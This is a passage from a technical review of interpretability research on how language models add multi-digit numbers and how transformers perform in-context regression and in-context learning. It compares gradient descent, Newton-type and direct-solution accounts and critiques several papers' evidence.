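In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. Together, the three groups contained about 60% of the MLP neurons per layer in the smaller model, so they are much less selective than the sets in the other studies. More importantly, these sums had no carries, so the swaps can't show whether the model carries as people do.

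Models that write a sum one digit at a time, from left to right, have to anticipate carries. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) propose that the models look only one column ahead. In 147 + 293, the tens add up to 13, so there must be a carry into the hundreds. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, and whether they produce a carry depends on the units, so a model that looks only at the tens has to guess.

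As the rule predicts, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B had much more trouble with the first digit when the tens digits added up to 9 than when they didn't. The paper also reports that the rule's predicted accuracy, 97.4%, closely matches the models' results, which ranged from 94.6% to 98.0%. But that prediction treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. If the digits are random, a tenth of pairs add up to 9, and the predicted accuracy is about 95%. The pattern of errors is therefore better evidence for the rule than the overall accuracy.

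Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, suggest a more gradual mechanism in Qwen3-4B, a newer open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They gave it 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and found that probes could read the sum of the current column and the incoming carry from its activations. The activations also varied smoothly with a quantity they call the carry potential:

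carry potential = (sum of next column)/10 + (sum of the column after)/100 + …

The correct carry is the whole-number part of the potential. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the potential with some random error and then rounds down, so mistakes should be most common when the potential is close to a whole number. The errors followed this pattern, and the wrong digits were usually off by one.

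This could also explain the trouble with 147 + 255, where the potential for the hundreds column is 0.9 + 0.12, or 1.02, so a slight underestimate would lose the carry. The sum 151 + 251 has the same potential, but its tens add up to 10, so looking one column ahead is enough. A model that has trouble with both sums is probably estimating the potential, while one that has trouble with only the first is probably looking one column ahead.

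The results for Qwen3-4B come mainly from the final layer, so they describe the model's state just before it writes a digit better than they describe the steps leading to that state. Still, estimating a carry from all the lower columns at once is quite different from passing it along from right to left.

### The method a model describes

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This method is correct, but it doesn't match the two paths the researchers had found. When they traced the answer again in this longer conversation, they found the same features producing it.

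"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" attributes the mismatch between Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of addition and its actual calculation to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating people's written descriptions of carrying, but it learned to add through changes to its weights that no text describes. Training did not require the explanation to draw on the calculation.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that models can misdescribe how they calculate, but reports experiments in which some of their reports on their own workings were accurate. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) investigates whether training can make such reports more faithful.

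A correct description wouldn't settle the matter either, since the model could have learned it from a paper about language models. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues that transcripts can't show whether an explanation draws on the process that produced the answer, because the model generates the explanation in a separate computation. For 36 + 59, researchers could leave the answer of 95 in place and alter the size and last-digit features only while the model writes its explanation. If its description of carrying didn't change, that would be evidence that the explanation doesn't depend on those features.

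## In-context regression: gradient descent, Newton's method or a direct solution

A prompt might give the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the number 3. A transformer trained to complete such prompts should output 6, because the second number in each pair is twice the first. The model's weights stay fixed while it processes the prompt, so anything it infers about this list has to be in its activations. Researchers call this in-context learning, and they disagree about which algorithm the model uses to do it.

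Most of the evidence comes from linear regression. For each prompt, the researchers draw a hidden weight vector w and some inputs x₁, …, x_N at random, and calculate the labels yᵢ = w·xᵢ. The transformer receives these pairs and one more input, the query, and has to predict the query's label. Every prompt has a new w, so a model can't succeed by memorising answers. Mathematicians know several ways to solve the problem:

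- **Gradient descent** starts from a guess at w and improves it in repeated small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the error.
- **Newton's method**, in the iterative form used here, repeatedly improves an estimate of a matrix inverse, which then gives w.
- **A direct solution** gets the best w from a formula that includes a division or, with several input dimensions, a matrix inverse.

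The transformers in this section were trained only on regression and closely related tasks, so whether models trained on text do anything similar is a separate question.

### A gradient step that is also attention

The usual measure of error for a guess w is

L(w) = (1/2N) · Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

One step of gradient descent from w = 0, with learning rate η, gives w = (η/N) · Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for the query is therefore

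prediction = (η/N) · Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_query)

An attention head computes a sum of the same form. It compares a vector from the current position (the query vector) with one from each other position (the keys), and uses the results to weight a third set of vectors (the values). A standard head first passes the comparisons through softmax, a function that turns them into positive weights adding up to 1. Without softmax, the head is "linear" and computes

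output = Σ valueᵢ · (keyᵢ · query)

If the keys are the inputs xᵢ, the query vector is x_query and the values are the labels multiplied by η/N, the two formulas are identical.

With the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), a query of 3 and a learning rate η of 0.2, η/N is 0.1. Gradient descent computes 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10 and multiplies it by 0.1, so w goes from 0 to 1 and the prediction is 3. The attention head computes 2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3) = 30, and multiplying by 0.1 also gives 3. The right answer is 6, so one step moves the prediction halfway there from 0.

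More layers can take more steps without storing w. In the construction from *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023), each layer subtracts the latest step's contribution to the predictions from the labels. After the first step, w = 1 predicts 1 for the first example and 2 for the second, and subtracting these leaves labels of 1 and 2. The same attention sum on the reduced labels gives 0.1 × (3 + 12), or 1.5. Adding this to the earlier 3 makes 4.5, which is what a second gradient step would predict.

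The match depends on several assumptions, including linear attention and tokens that each combine an input with its label. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) repeats the derivation but warns that practical transformers violate these assumptions.

Another condition is that gradient descent starts from w = 0. If the hidden weights averaged 5, it would make sense to start from 5, but the first prediction would then need an extra term, 5 × x_query, which the attention sum doesn't supply. Von Oswald and colleagues' general construction handles this by writing the starting prediction, with its sign reversed, into the query's empty label slot. In their experiments the slot held 0 and the hidden weights averaged 0, so the problem didn't arise. A 2025 workshop paper states the condition in its title, *The initialization determines whether in-context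 learning is gradient descent*. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) proves that a transformer with several layers can run gradient descent from any starting point, but the proof isn't evidence about what training produces.

### What training finds in a single layer

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on prompts with ten examples and ten input dimensions, then compared it with their hand-built layer on 10,000 new tasks. They measured the difference between the two layers' predictions. They also computed each layer's sensitivity to the query, which is how much the prediction changes as each coordinate of the query changes, and measured the angle and distance between the two sensitivities. For a linear predictor, the sensitivity is the implied w. The two layers agreed almost perfectly.

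Since different algorithms could produce the same predictions, the researchers also compared the weights. After they corrected for an arbitrary scale factor, the trained weights matched the constructed ones. Averaging the two sets of weights produced a layer with the same loss as either. The trained layer and gradient descent also became less accurate in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. When the researchers reduced the step size and applied each one 50 times in a row, the error fell at the same rate.

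This is unusually direct evidence because it includes the weights. But a single layer of linear attention can implement few other algorithms. Its output is a sum of products of pairs of entries from the examples, multiplied by the query. Because w and −w are equally likely, only the products that contain exactly one label are useful on average, and these always combine into Σ yᵢxᵢ. Training only determines the matrix that multiplies this sum, so the design nearly fixes the algorithm in advance, as it does for modular addition under constant attention.

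Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved which matrix is best. For inputs from a normal distribution, the layer with the lowest possible loss takes one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which means that it multiplies the gradient by a matrix so that steps can be longer in some directions than in others. In a direction where the inputs have variance λ, the step is

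1 / ( λ(N+1)/N + (sum of all the variances)/N )

If all d variances equal 1, this simplifies to N/(N + d + 1). For ten examples in ten dimensions, the best rate is 10/21, or about 0.48. With 1,000 examples it rises to about 0.99, because the examples then give a much more reliable estimate of w. The matrix is part of the trained weights, so it suits the typical prompt and can't adapt to an unusual one.

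The proof is weaker for deeper models. Ahn and colleagues show that certain critical points of the loss correspond to one preconditioned step per layer. A critical point is a setting of the weights where the loss is flat, but not necessarily at its lowest. In their experiments with three layers, training produced weights of the predicted form and a loss close to zero, which suggests that the loss may be lowest at these points.

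### Ordinary transformers and the least-squares answer

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, studied transformers with softmax attention and feed-forward layers. They too began with constructions by hand. One carries out a gradient step by chaining simple operations such as copying, multiplying and adding, each of which takes one layer. The other carries out a step towards the direct solution of ridge regression, a version of the problem that penalises large weights:

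w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here the rows of X are the inputs, y is the list of labels, I is the identity matrix and λ now sets the strength of the penalty. The construction avoids inverting the whole matrix by using the Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates a known inverse when an example is added. For d input dimensions, the number of activation entries it needs is proportional to d², compared with d for the gradient step.

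The researchers then trained a 16-layer model and compared it with textbook methods. They measured the average squared difference between the model's predictions and each method's, and the difference between the weights those predictions implied. To find the model's implied weights, they fitted a linear function to its answers on many queries. By both measures, the model was very close to ordinary least squares, which chooses the w that minimises the squared error. When there were fewer examples than dimensions, many choices of w fitted perfectly, and the model matched the smallest one. When the labels were noisy, it matched ridge regression with the best penalty for that level of noise.

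These results are about the function the model computes. Gradient descent started from zero and Newton's method both end up at the smallest w that fits the data, so a model that matches least squares could have used either method or a direct formula. Akyürek and colleagues accept this and place the comparison at Marr's computational level.

The results for shallower models seem more informative. Models with one layer were closest to a single gradient step, those with two to four layers to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares. But even the single gradient step wasn't a close match for the one-layer models. The deeper models also don't have to be using a different algorithm, because gradient descent that stops early gives answers much like those of ridge regression. A single method that takes more steps in deeper models could produce all three results.

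Akyürek and colleagues also probed the activations for the vector Xᵀy and the least-squares w. Using non-linear probes, they could decode the first from about layer 7 and the second from about layer 12. The probes did much worse on a control model trained with a fixed w. All three methods would compute Xᵀy before w, so the order doesn't distinguish them. Gradient descent from zero begins with a multiple of Xᵀy, the direct formula multiplies Xᵀy by an inverse, and Newton's method multiplies it by an estimate of that inverse. To tell the methods apart, researchers needed to look at how the estimate of w develops between those layers.

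### How fast the error falls from layer to layer

In the example, the direct solution is w = 10/5 = 2, where 10 is the sum of the products xᵢyᵢ and 5 is S, the sum of the squared inputs. Newton's method gets there without dividing. It keeps an estimate m of 1/S and repeatedly replaces it with

m′ = 2m − S·m²

Starting from 0.1, m becomes 0.15, 0.1875 and 0.1992, approaching 1/5. Multiplying each estimate by 10 gives an estimate of w.

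| Estimate of w | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, rate 0.2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| Newton's method | 1 | 1.5 | 1.875 | 1.992 |

Gradient descent halves the remaining error at each step. Newton's method squares the fraction of the error that remains, so that fraction goes from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256. If Newton's starting point counts as step 0, its estimate at step k equals gradient descent's estimate at step 2ᵏ. This match holds in any number of dimensions, with S = XᵀX and the update M′ = 2M − MSM, as long as M starts as a multiple of the identity matrix.

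A researcher who read 1.875 from one layer therefore couldn't tell whether the model had taken four gradient steps or two Newton steps. Comparing successive layers is more informative, because the number of equivalent gradient steps should increase by one with each layer if the layer takes one gradient step, and double if it takes one Newton step.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, made this comparison on a 12-layer GPT-2 model with up to 40 examples in 20 dimensions. For each layer, they found the number of steps of each algorithm that best matched the layer's predictions. They measured the match by the cosine similarity between the layer's errors and the algorithm's, and by the similarity between the weights each implied.

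From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The equivalent number of gradient steps grew exponentially, with some layers corresponding to hundreds of steps. This rules out the idea that each layer of an ordinary transformer takes one plain gradient step, which would be the simple extension of the one-layer result.

The second test used inputs that vary much more in some directions than in others. The condition number of S, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest, measures how uneven they are. Suppose the two eigenvalues are 100 and 1. The steep direction limits how long the steps can safely be, and at a rate that suits it, gradient descent removes only 1% of the error in the other direction per step. Reducing that error by 99% takes 459 steps. Newton's method needs nine, since 2⁹ is 512. In general, for a condition number κ and a target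 error ε, the number of steps grows in proportion to

gradient descent: κ · log(1/ε)

Newton's method: log κ + log log(1/ε)

Fu and colleagues trained the model on inputs with a condition number of 100, choosing the steep directions at random for each prompt. The model still did about as well as 21 Newton iterations, the same number as on even inputs, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to do as well. Because the steep directions vary, no fixed matrix suits every prompt, so the model can't rely on a correction stored in its weights, like the one in Ahn and colleagues' single layer. It must work out the correction from the examples it is given.

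For comparison, Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads its input in order and has a limited memory. Its predictions didn't improve from layer to layer, and it fitted recent examples better than early ones, much like gradient descent on one example at a time. So their test doesn't detect Newton's method in every network that learns regression.

### What the rate leaves open

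To get predictions from intermediate layers, Fu and colleagues froze the model and trained a new readout, a weighted sum of the activations, for every layer. As with any probe, the readout can do some of the computation itself. If a layer's activations contain the results of the first two gradient steps in the example, 3 and 4.5, a readout that computes 2 × 4.5 − 3 gets the exact answer, 6, although the model's own best estimate is only 4.5. This extrapolation is less precise when prompts differ in how quickly the error shrinks, and a fixed readout can't invert a new matrix for every prompt, so it is unlikely to explain a gap of hundreds of steps. But it could make each layer look somewhat more advanced than it is. Fu and colleagues did not apply a similar readout to the gradient-descent estimates.

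The measured rate also fits more than one fast algorithm. BFGS, which gradually builds an estimate of how the gradient changes, matched the layers linearly, as Newton's method did. Conjugate gradient, another standard method, was too slow to match. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that the model approximates some second-order method, one that uses the error's curvature as well as its slope.

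They also proved that a transformer can run k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers, with three of the extra layers for setup and five for reading out the answer. This construction runs one iteration per layer and uses a different form of attention from the trained model. The trained model progressed about three times as fast, so it can't be following the construction step by step.

### One update with two names

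Von Oswald and colleagues had already found that plain gradient descent was too slow to describe deeper models. Their linear-attention models with two or more layers generally outperformed the same number of gradient steps. Early in training the models resembled gradient descent, but by the end they were much closer to a variant that the researchers named GD++. Besides the gradient step, GD++ changes the inputs at every layer:

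x ← (I − γXXᵀ) x

In this formula, the columns of X are the examples and γ is a small number. The change shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most. The labels remain a linear function of the inputs, so the problem is still linear regression, but it is easier to solve.

If the eigenvalues are again 100 and 1, and γ is chosen to halve the inputs in the steep direction, the 100 becomes 25 and the 1 barely changes. Repeating this at each layer takes the condition number from 100 to about 25, then 6.6, then 1.9, after which a few ordinary gradient steps are enough. Each layer divides the condition number by roughly four, so the number of layers required grows with its logarithm, as in Newton's method.

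A two-layer model that used the same weights twice matched GD++ closely, and averaging its weights with those of a hand-built GD++ model did not increase the loss. Five-layer models with separate weights for each layer also behaved like GD++ once the researchers had fitted a learning rate and a γ for each layer. But averaging the weights increased the loss for these models, so the evidence from their weights is weaker.

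Vladymyrov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024. According to a later version of Fu and colleagues' paper, they found that a variant of gradient descent can mimic Newton's method by implicitly approximating the inverse, and that it reaches second-order convergence rates. Fu and colleagues count this as support for their claim, but it supports von Oswald and colleagues' claim just as well, since the algorithm is built from gradient steps.

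In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) trained linear-attention models to fill in a missing block of a matrix, a task that includes regression as a special case. They then read the update rule from the trained weights. The important weight matrices were almost diagonal, with only three numbers that varied from layer to layer. This rule reproduced the activations at every layer with a mean squared error of at most 0.0006.

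For regression, the rule is the same as GD++. Lutz and colleagues prove that it has second-order convergence. They note that the part that changes the inputs closely resembles the Newton–Schulz method for inverting a matrix, which Fu and colleagues call iterative Newton. The part that changes the predictions resembles gradient descent, so "gradient descent" and "iterative Newton" each describe about half of the update.

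Newton's method is gradient descent with the inverse of S as the preconditioner, so "gradient descent" and "second-order method" are compatible descriptions if gradient descent may include a correction computed from the prompt. Three more specific claims do conflict: that each layer takes a plain gradient step, that it applies a correction fixed in training, and that it computes a correction from the examples. For deep models, the evidence favours the third.

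GD++ and Fu and colleagues' Newton construction also still differ in what their middle layers contain. In GD++, the labels shrink from layer to layer while the query's prediction builds up. In the Newton construction, the labels stay unchanged until the inverse is ready. Activation patching could distinguish the two. Suppose a model has processed the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) with a query of 3, and a researcher replaces its label activations after two layers with those from a run on (1, 3) and (2, 6). A model following the Newton construction should switch completely to the new answer, 9. A model taking plain gradient steps that each halve the error would already have accumulated 4.5 from the old labels and would add only a quarter of the new answer, so it should end up at 6.75. GD++ would also give a mixture of the old and new answers, but a different number.

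### A correction that nobody had listed

Other algorithms are also possible. In *A Transformer-Derived Iterative Preconditioner*, Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with softmax attention on systems of 15 equations with 15 unknowns. The way its error fell across layers matched neither gradient descent nor conjugate gradient, so they looked in the weights for the update the model was applying.

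They found that each layer adds a weighted mixture of the examples to every example, and adds the same mixture of their labels to its label. For example, adding half of the pair (2, 4) to the pair (1, 2) gives (2, 4), which still fits y = 2x. The weights depend only on the inputs. The mixing makes the examples less alike, which makes the regression easier to solve. In the median case, the condition number fell from about 3,000 to below 10 at the best layer. A version of the model with two numbers per layer explained more than 98% of the variance in the original model's predictions.

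This update has the same purpose as the change of inputs in GD++, but it chooses the mixture differently. The model may have learned it partly because of the experimental design. The researchers applied a random rotation to the data at every layer, during both training and analysis, to stop the model from relying on arbitrary coordinates. This made the weights much easier to interpret, but an ordinary transformer has no such rotations and might learn something else.

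Softmax is a more general obstacle to carrying over results from linear attention. Von Oswald and colleagues found that models with softmax and layer normalisation (a step that rescales each position's activations) still resembled their construction, but less closely. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) shows that softmax attention behaves like linear attention when the prompt is extremely long, so the results may carry over to such prompts, but this doesn't establish that they hold for a list of ten examples. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) describes it as still unclear whether findings from simplified models apply to standard transformers, which also differ in having feed-forward layers and causal attention, where a position can't use later ones.

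### Dividing instead of iterating

A transformer might also calculate the regression solution directly from a formula, without iterating. The formula requires division, but attention and matrix multiplication only multiply and add. Akyürek and colleagues' construction for ridge regression therefore divides using layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a position's activations and divides by their standard deviation.

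Hagiwara developed the idea for regression with one input, a slope and an intercept, where the least-squares prediction for a query u is

prediction = ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄)

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the inputs and labels, V is the variance of the inputs and C is their covariance with the labels. For the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), the averages are 1.5 and 3, V is 0.25 and C is 0.5. The slope, C/V, is 2, and the prediction for an input of 3 is 3 + 2 × 1.5, or 6.

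*In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026) gives a first version that needs only two layers but works only for long prompts, because the query gets mixed into the averages. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026) removes this restriction with a mask that keeps the query out of the averages. The first layer subtracts the averages. The second computes C and V and arranges them so that the standard deviation in layer normalisation is proportional to V, which makes the normalisation divide C by V.

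To test whether training produces this method, Hagiwara trained ten small models of the same design, with 50 noisy examples per prompt. If a model divides by V in the predicted way, 1/V should correlate strongly with 1 over the standard deviation in its second layer. The correlation was above 0.9 in two of the ten runs.

| Run | Average squared error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000058 | 0.97 |
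| 5 | 0.000109 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 0.000095 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.000090 | 0.46 |

Run 1 was the most accurate of the ten, but runs 6 and 10 were more accurate than run 5 despite showing little sign of the predicted division, so whatever method they use works about as well. It therefore seems that training can produce the direct solution but usually doesn't, even under favourable conditions. Hagiwara had trained the models on the least-squares answers themselves and penalised large output weights to encourage a compact solution.

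Hagiwara found that run 1's output is almost exactly the sum of the three terms in the formula, with coefficients of 1.000, 1.000 and −1.003. But that mostly confirms that the model learned to give the answers it was trained on. Four well-tuned gradient steps, with the averages already subtracted, reach an error of 0.000061, nearly the same as run 1's. Hagiwara's main argument against gradient descent is that two layers are probably too few for four steps. That argument and the correlation of 0.97 together make division the more likely explanation for run 1.

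A more direct test would be to intervene on the layer normalisation. A researcher could fix the second layer's standard deviation at its usual value for prompts with V = 1, then give the model a prompt with V = 0.5. If the model uses the normalisation to divide by V, it should divide by 1 instead of 0.5, and the slope of its predictions should be half the correct value. If the model gets the slope in some other way, we have no reason to expect an error of exactly that size.

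## In-context learning in pretrained language models

The regression models in the last section were trained on nearly the same kind of prompt that researchers later tested them on. A general-purpose language model trains on ordinary text, yet it can pick up a task from a few examples. Given "France: Paris, Australia: Canberra, Turkey:", a capable model will continue with "Ankara". That answer isn't in the prompt, so the model must have stored it during training, and the examples only show which fact about Turkey to give.

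One proposal is that the model takes gradient steps on the examples in its prompt, much as in training. Competing proposals are that it copies earlier patterns, or that it identifies a task it already knows and carries it out.

### Attention as a training step

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, described learning from a prompt as implicit fine-tuning. Their derivation concerns a single attention head and, like the regression constructions, leaves out softmax. The head's output is then a sum over positions, which they split into the query's own tokens and the tokens of the examples:

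output = W₀q + Σ vᵢ(kᵢ · q) = (W₀ + Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q

Here q is the query vector, kᵢ and vᵢ are the keys and values of the example tokens, and W₀ is the matrix that the head would apply with no examples in the prompt. Gradient descent changes a linear layer in a similar way:

new weights = W₀ + Σ eᵢxᵢᵀ

Here xᵢ is the layer's input for training example i, and the error signal eᵢ is the gradient at the layer's output times the negative learning rate. Both formulas sum one product of two vectors per item, so Dai and colleagues treat the values vᵢ as "meta-gradients" that the model computes during its forward pass.

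The match is only in form. An error signal must be zero when the layer already gives the right output, but the derivation doesn't require this of the values. Any attention head without softmax fits the first formula, whatever its values contain. In the one-layer regression model of von Oswald and colleagues, the trained weights showed that the values did carry the labels, as gradient descent requires. Showing that a pretrained model's values carry what gradient descent requires takes separate evidence.

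Dai and colleagues tested whether in-context learning resembles fine-tuning in two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text-classification datasets. They put up to 32 examples in the prompt. Separately, they fine-tuned the same model on the same examples in the same order, taking one step per example and changing only the matrices that produce keys and values. They compared the two procedures in four ways.

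| Measure (average over six datasets) | 1.3B model | 2.7B model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the queries that fine-tuning fixed, the share that prompting also fixed | 85.6% | 89.4% | none |
| Similarity of the changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 | about 0 for random changes |
| Similarity of attention to the query's tokens | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 without fine-tuning |
| Rank correlation of attention to the examples' tokens | 0.193 | 0.214 | about 0 for random attention |

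The first measure is weak evidence because prompting worked so much better than fine-tuning. On one sentiment dataset, the smaller model was right 70.5% of the time with no examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with examples in the prompt. Adding examples therefore cut the error rate from 29.5% to 7.3%, so it must have fixed at least three-quarters of the model's original mistakes. The reported 91.8% for this dataset could easily arise without any special link to fine-tuning.

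The other measures have baselines, but most of those baselines are easy to beat. Two procedures that push the same model towards the same labels would probably resemble each other more than random changes do, even if they used different algorithms.

Dai and colleagues also designed a new form of attention by analogy with momentum, a common addition to gradient descent that averages past steps. It raised average accuracy on six tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%, which they count as further support. But it also makes attention favour recent tokens, which they note is known to help language models, and this could also explain the gain.

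### Weights that could and weights that do

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish two claims. The weaker claim is that, for a given task, a transformer can have weights that carry out gradient descent on the examples in a prompt. The stronger claim is that pretraining produces weights that do this on any well-defined task. Models built by hand or trained on regression tasks support only the weaker claim.

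Shen and colleagues' main argument against the stronger claim is that in-context learning can't be equivalent to standard gradient descent because it depends on the order of the examples. Standard gradient descent averages the gradient over all the examples before each step, so shuffling them makes no difference. But when they gave LLaMA-7B, a Meta model from 2023, the same eight news-classification examples in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied considerably.

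However, Dai and colleagues compared in-context learning with fine-tuning that took one step per example, and the result of this sequential fine-tuning depends on the order of the examples. Suppose a model has a single weight, which starts at 0, and is trained on two conflicting examples, (1, 2) and (1, 4). Each step moves the prediction a fraction η of the way towards the current label.

| η | Final prediction, label 2 first | Final prediction, label 4 first |
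|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 |

Shen and colleagues anticipated this reply and also tested stochastic gradient descent, which can take its steps on one example at a time, and Adam, a variant that adjusts its step sizes. LLaMA-7B was still significantly more sensitive to the order of its prompt than to the order of training with either method. This counts against an equivalence with those training runs, but not against every sequential form of gradient descent. In the table, raising the step size η from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the effect of order 25 times as large, and a model that ran gradient descent on its activations wouldn't have to use the step sizes that suit an optimiser working on its weights.

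A second argument compares the weights in von Oswald and colleagues' construction with LLaMA's. At LLaMA's size, the construction would have zeros in more than 99.99% of the key and query matrix entries and about 75% of the value matrix entries. LLaMA's matrices have far fewer entries near zero. But the number of zeros depends on the choice of coordinates. For example, the matrix [1 0; 0 0] keeps one direction and discards the other. If the axes are rotated by 45°, the same operation becomes [0.5 0.5; 0.5 0.5], which has no zeros. Pretraining need not align a computation with the coordinate axes, so LLaMA's dense matrices rule out the construction as written but not the algorithm it implements.

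Shen and colleagues also compared the outputs of prompting and fine-tuning. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the examples they used in prompts, changing either the whole model or only the value matrix of one layer. The ten most likely next tokens after fine-tuning and after prompting overlapped less than those from two prompts with the same examples in different orders. Fine-tuning also used examples much less efficiently, reaching 42% accuracy on the news dataset with eight and 69% with 512.

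This is good evidence that prompting has a different effect from thorough fine-tuning. But each fine-tuning run made 200 passes through a handful of examples, which, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge, tends to cause overfitting. Dai and colleagues had made only one pass. The implicit model that the regression papers describe could also lie in some other subset of the weights, and there are far too many subsets to test them all.

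### High scores from untrained networks

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, re-examined the similarity measures using the same 1.3-billion-parameter model and found a flaw in the measure for attention output. Dai and colleagues had scaled every output vector to length 1 before calculating how it changed, which can make changes look similar when they are not.

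Suppose a model's output without examples is (1, 0, 0). Prompting adds (0, √3, 0) and fine-tuning adds (0, 0, √3). These changes are at right angles, so their similarity should be 0. Scaling the new outputs to length 1 gives (½, √3/2, 0) and (½, 0, √3/2). Subtracting the original output leaves (−½, √3/2, 0) and (−½, 0, √3/2), whose similarity is 0.25. That is higher than either average Dai and colleagues reported. When Deutch and colleagues dropped the scaling, the average score for the real model fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

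They also corrected the measure for attention to the query's tokens. The original compared the attention patterns themselves, which are partly alike simply because they come from the same model. The corrected version compares how prompting and fine-tuning change those patterns.

Next, they ran both procedures on a network with random weights. Such a network can't learn from examples in a prompt, so a learned algorithm can't explain any similarity it shows.

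| Dataset | Attention output: trained | Attention output: untrained | Attention pattern: trained | Attention pattern: untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| SST5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| MR | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CB | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

For attention output, the untrained model scores at least as high as the trained one on four of the five datasets, so that measure provides no evidence of learned gradient descent. For attention patterns, the trained model scores much higher on SST5 and somewhat higher on Subj, and the two models score similarly on the rest. Deutch and colleagues conclude that untrained models do at least as well as trained ones, which is true for attention output but too strong for attention patterns.

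Their other objection doesn't depend on any measure. In a forward pass, a layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. In fine-tuning, the gradient for a layer's weights also depends on the later layers, because it is computed backwards from the final output. When a model processes a prompt, its fifth layer runs before the twentieth, so it can't use the error the twentieth will produce. Training might have built in a rough estimate of that error, but the forward pass can't copy fine-tuning exactly.

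Deutch and colleagues therefore tried a version of gradient descent that respects this limit. It applies the model's final matrix to each layer's output to get an early prediction, then updates the layer using only that prediction's error. This raised the average similarity from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention output and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention patterns. These scores are still low, and the researchers acknowledge that the improvement may have causes unrelated to their hypothesis.

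### A weight change that always exists

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, approach the question through the MLP instead of attention. Let W be the MLP's first matrix. When the query stands alone, attention passes the MLP a vector a. When a context comes before it, attention passes a + d. The effect of the context can then be rewritten exactly as a change in W:

W(a + d) = (W + W d aᵀ/|a|²) a

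The right-hand side contains only the original vector a and a modified matrix, with no context. An example is W = [1 1; 0 2], a = (1, 2) and d = (2, 1).

- **With the context:** a + d is (3, 3), and W turns it into (6, 6).
- **With changed weights:** W d is (3, 2) and |a|² is 5, so the change is [0.6 1.2; 0.4 0.8] and the new matrix is [1.6 2.2; 0.4 2.8]. Multiplying it by (1, 2) also gives (6, 6).

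Every row of the change is a multiple of a, so the change has rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero matrix can have. Of all the changes that work, it has the smallest sum of squared entries, and it has no effect on vectors at right angles to a. In a real transformer, the attention output also bypasses the MLP through the residual stream, so a constant vector that the MLP adds to its output has to change too. Dherin and colleagues prove that, with this second change, the result extends to a whole stack of layers.

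The identity holds for any matrix W, any d and any nonzero a, because aᵀa/|a|² is 1. It therefore applies to a network with random weights, a prompt full of gibberish, and a model that solves regression by Newton's method. Since every account predicts it, the identity is no evidence that language models learn by gradient descent.

The equivalent matrix changes with each token added to the context, and Dherin and colleagues also write each change as a gradient step. But any series of values can be written this way. If a number w goes from 5 to 3 to 8, the first change is a gradient step on the loss 2w and the second is one on −5w, both with a learning rate of 1. Gradient descent is informative as an explanation when the loss measures error on a task and stays the same kind of loss from step to step.

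Dherin and colleagues describe the weight change as part of a computation that "is never performed on the hardware", and they acknowledge in a remark that the gradient form follows from algebra alone. They argue that the steps are interesting because they contain the marginal effect of each new token on the attention output.

Some of their other claims are more useful because they could have turned out false. They show that, with linear attention and specially chosen weights, the implicit change is exactly one step of gradient descent on the squared error. Like von Oswald and colleagues' construction, this shows what weights could do. They also trained a transformer on regression and compared its implicit weight changes with those from fine-tuning the MLP on the same examples. The two kinds of change reduced the error in similar ways and pointed in similar directions. This is evidence about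 a regression model, and repeating the comparison on an untrained network would show how much of the similarity in direction comes from training.
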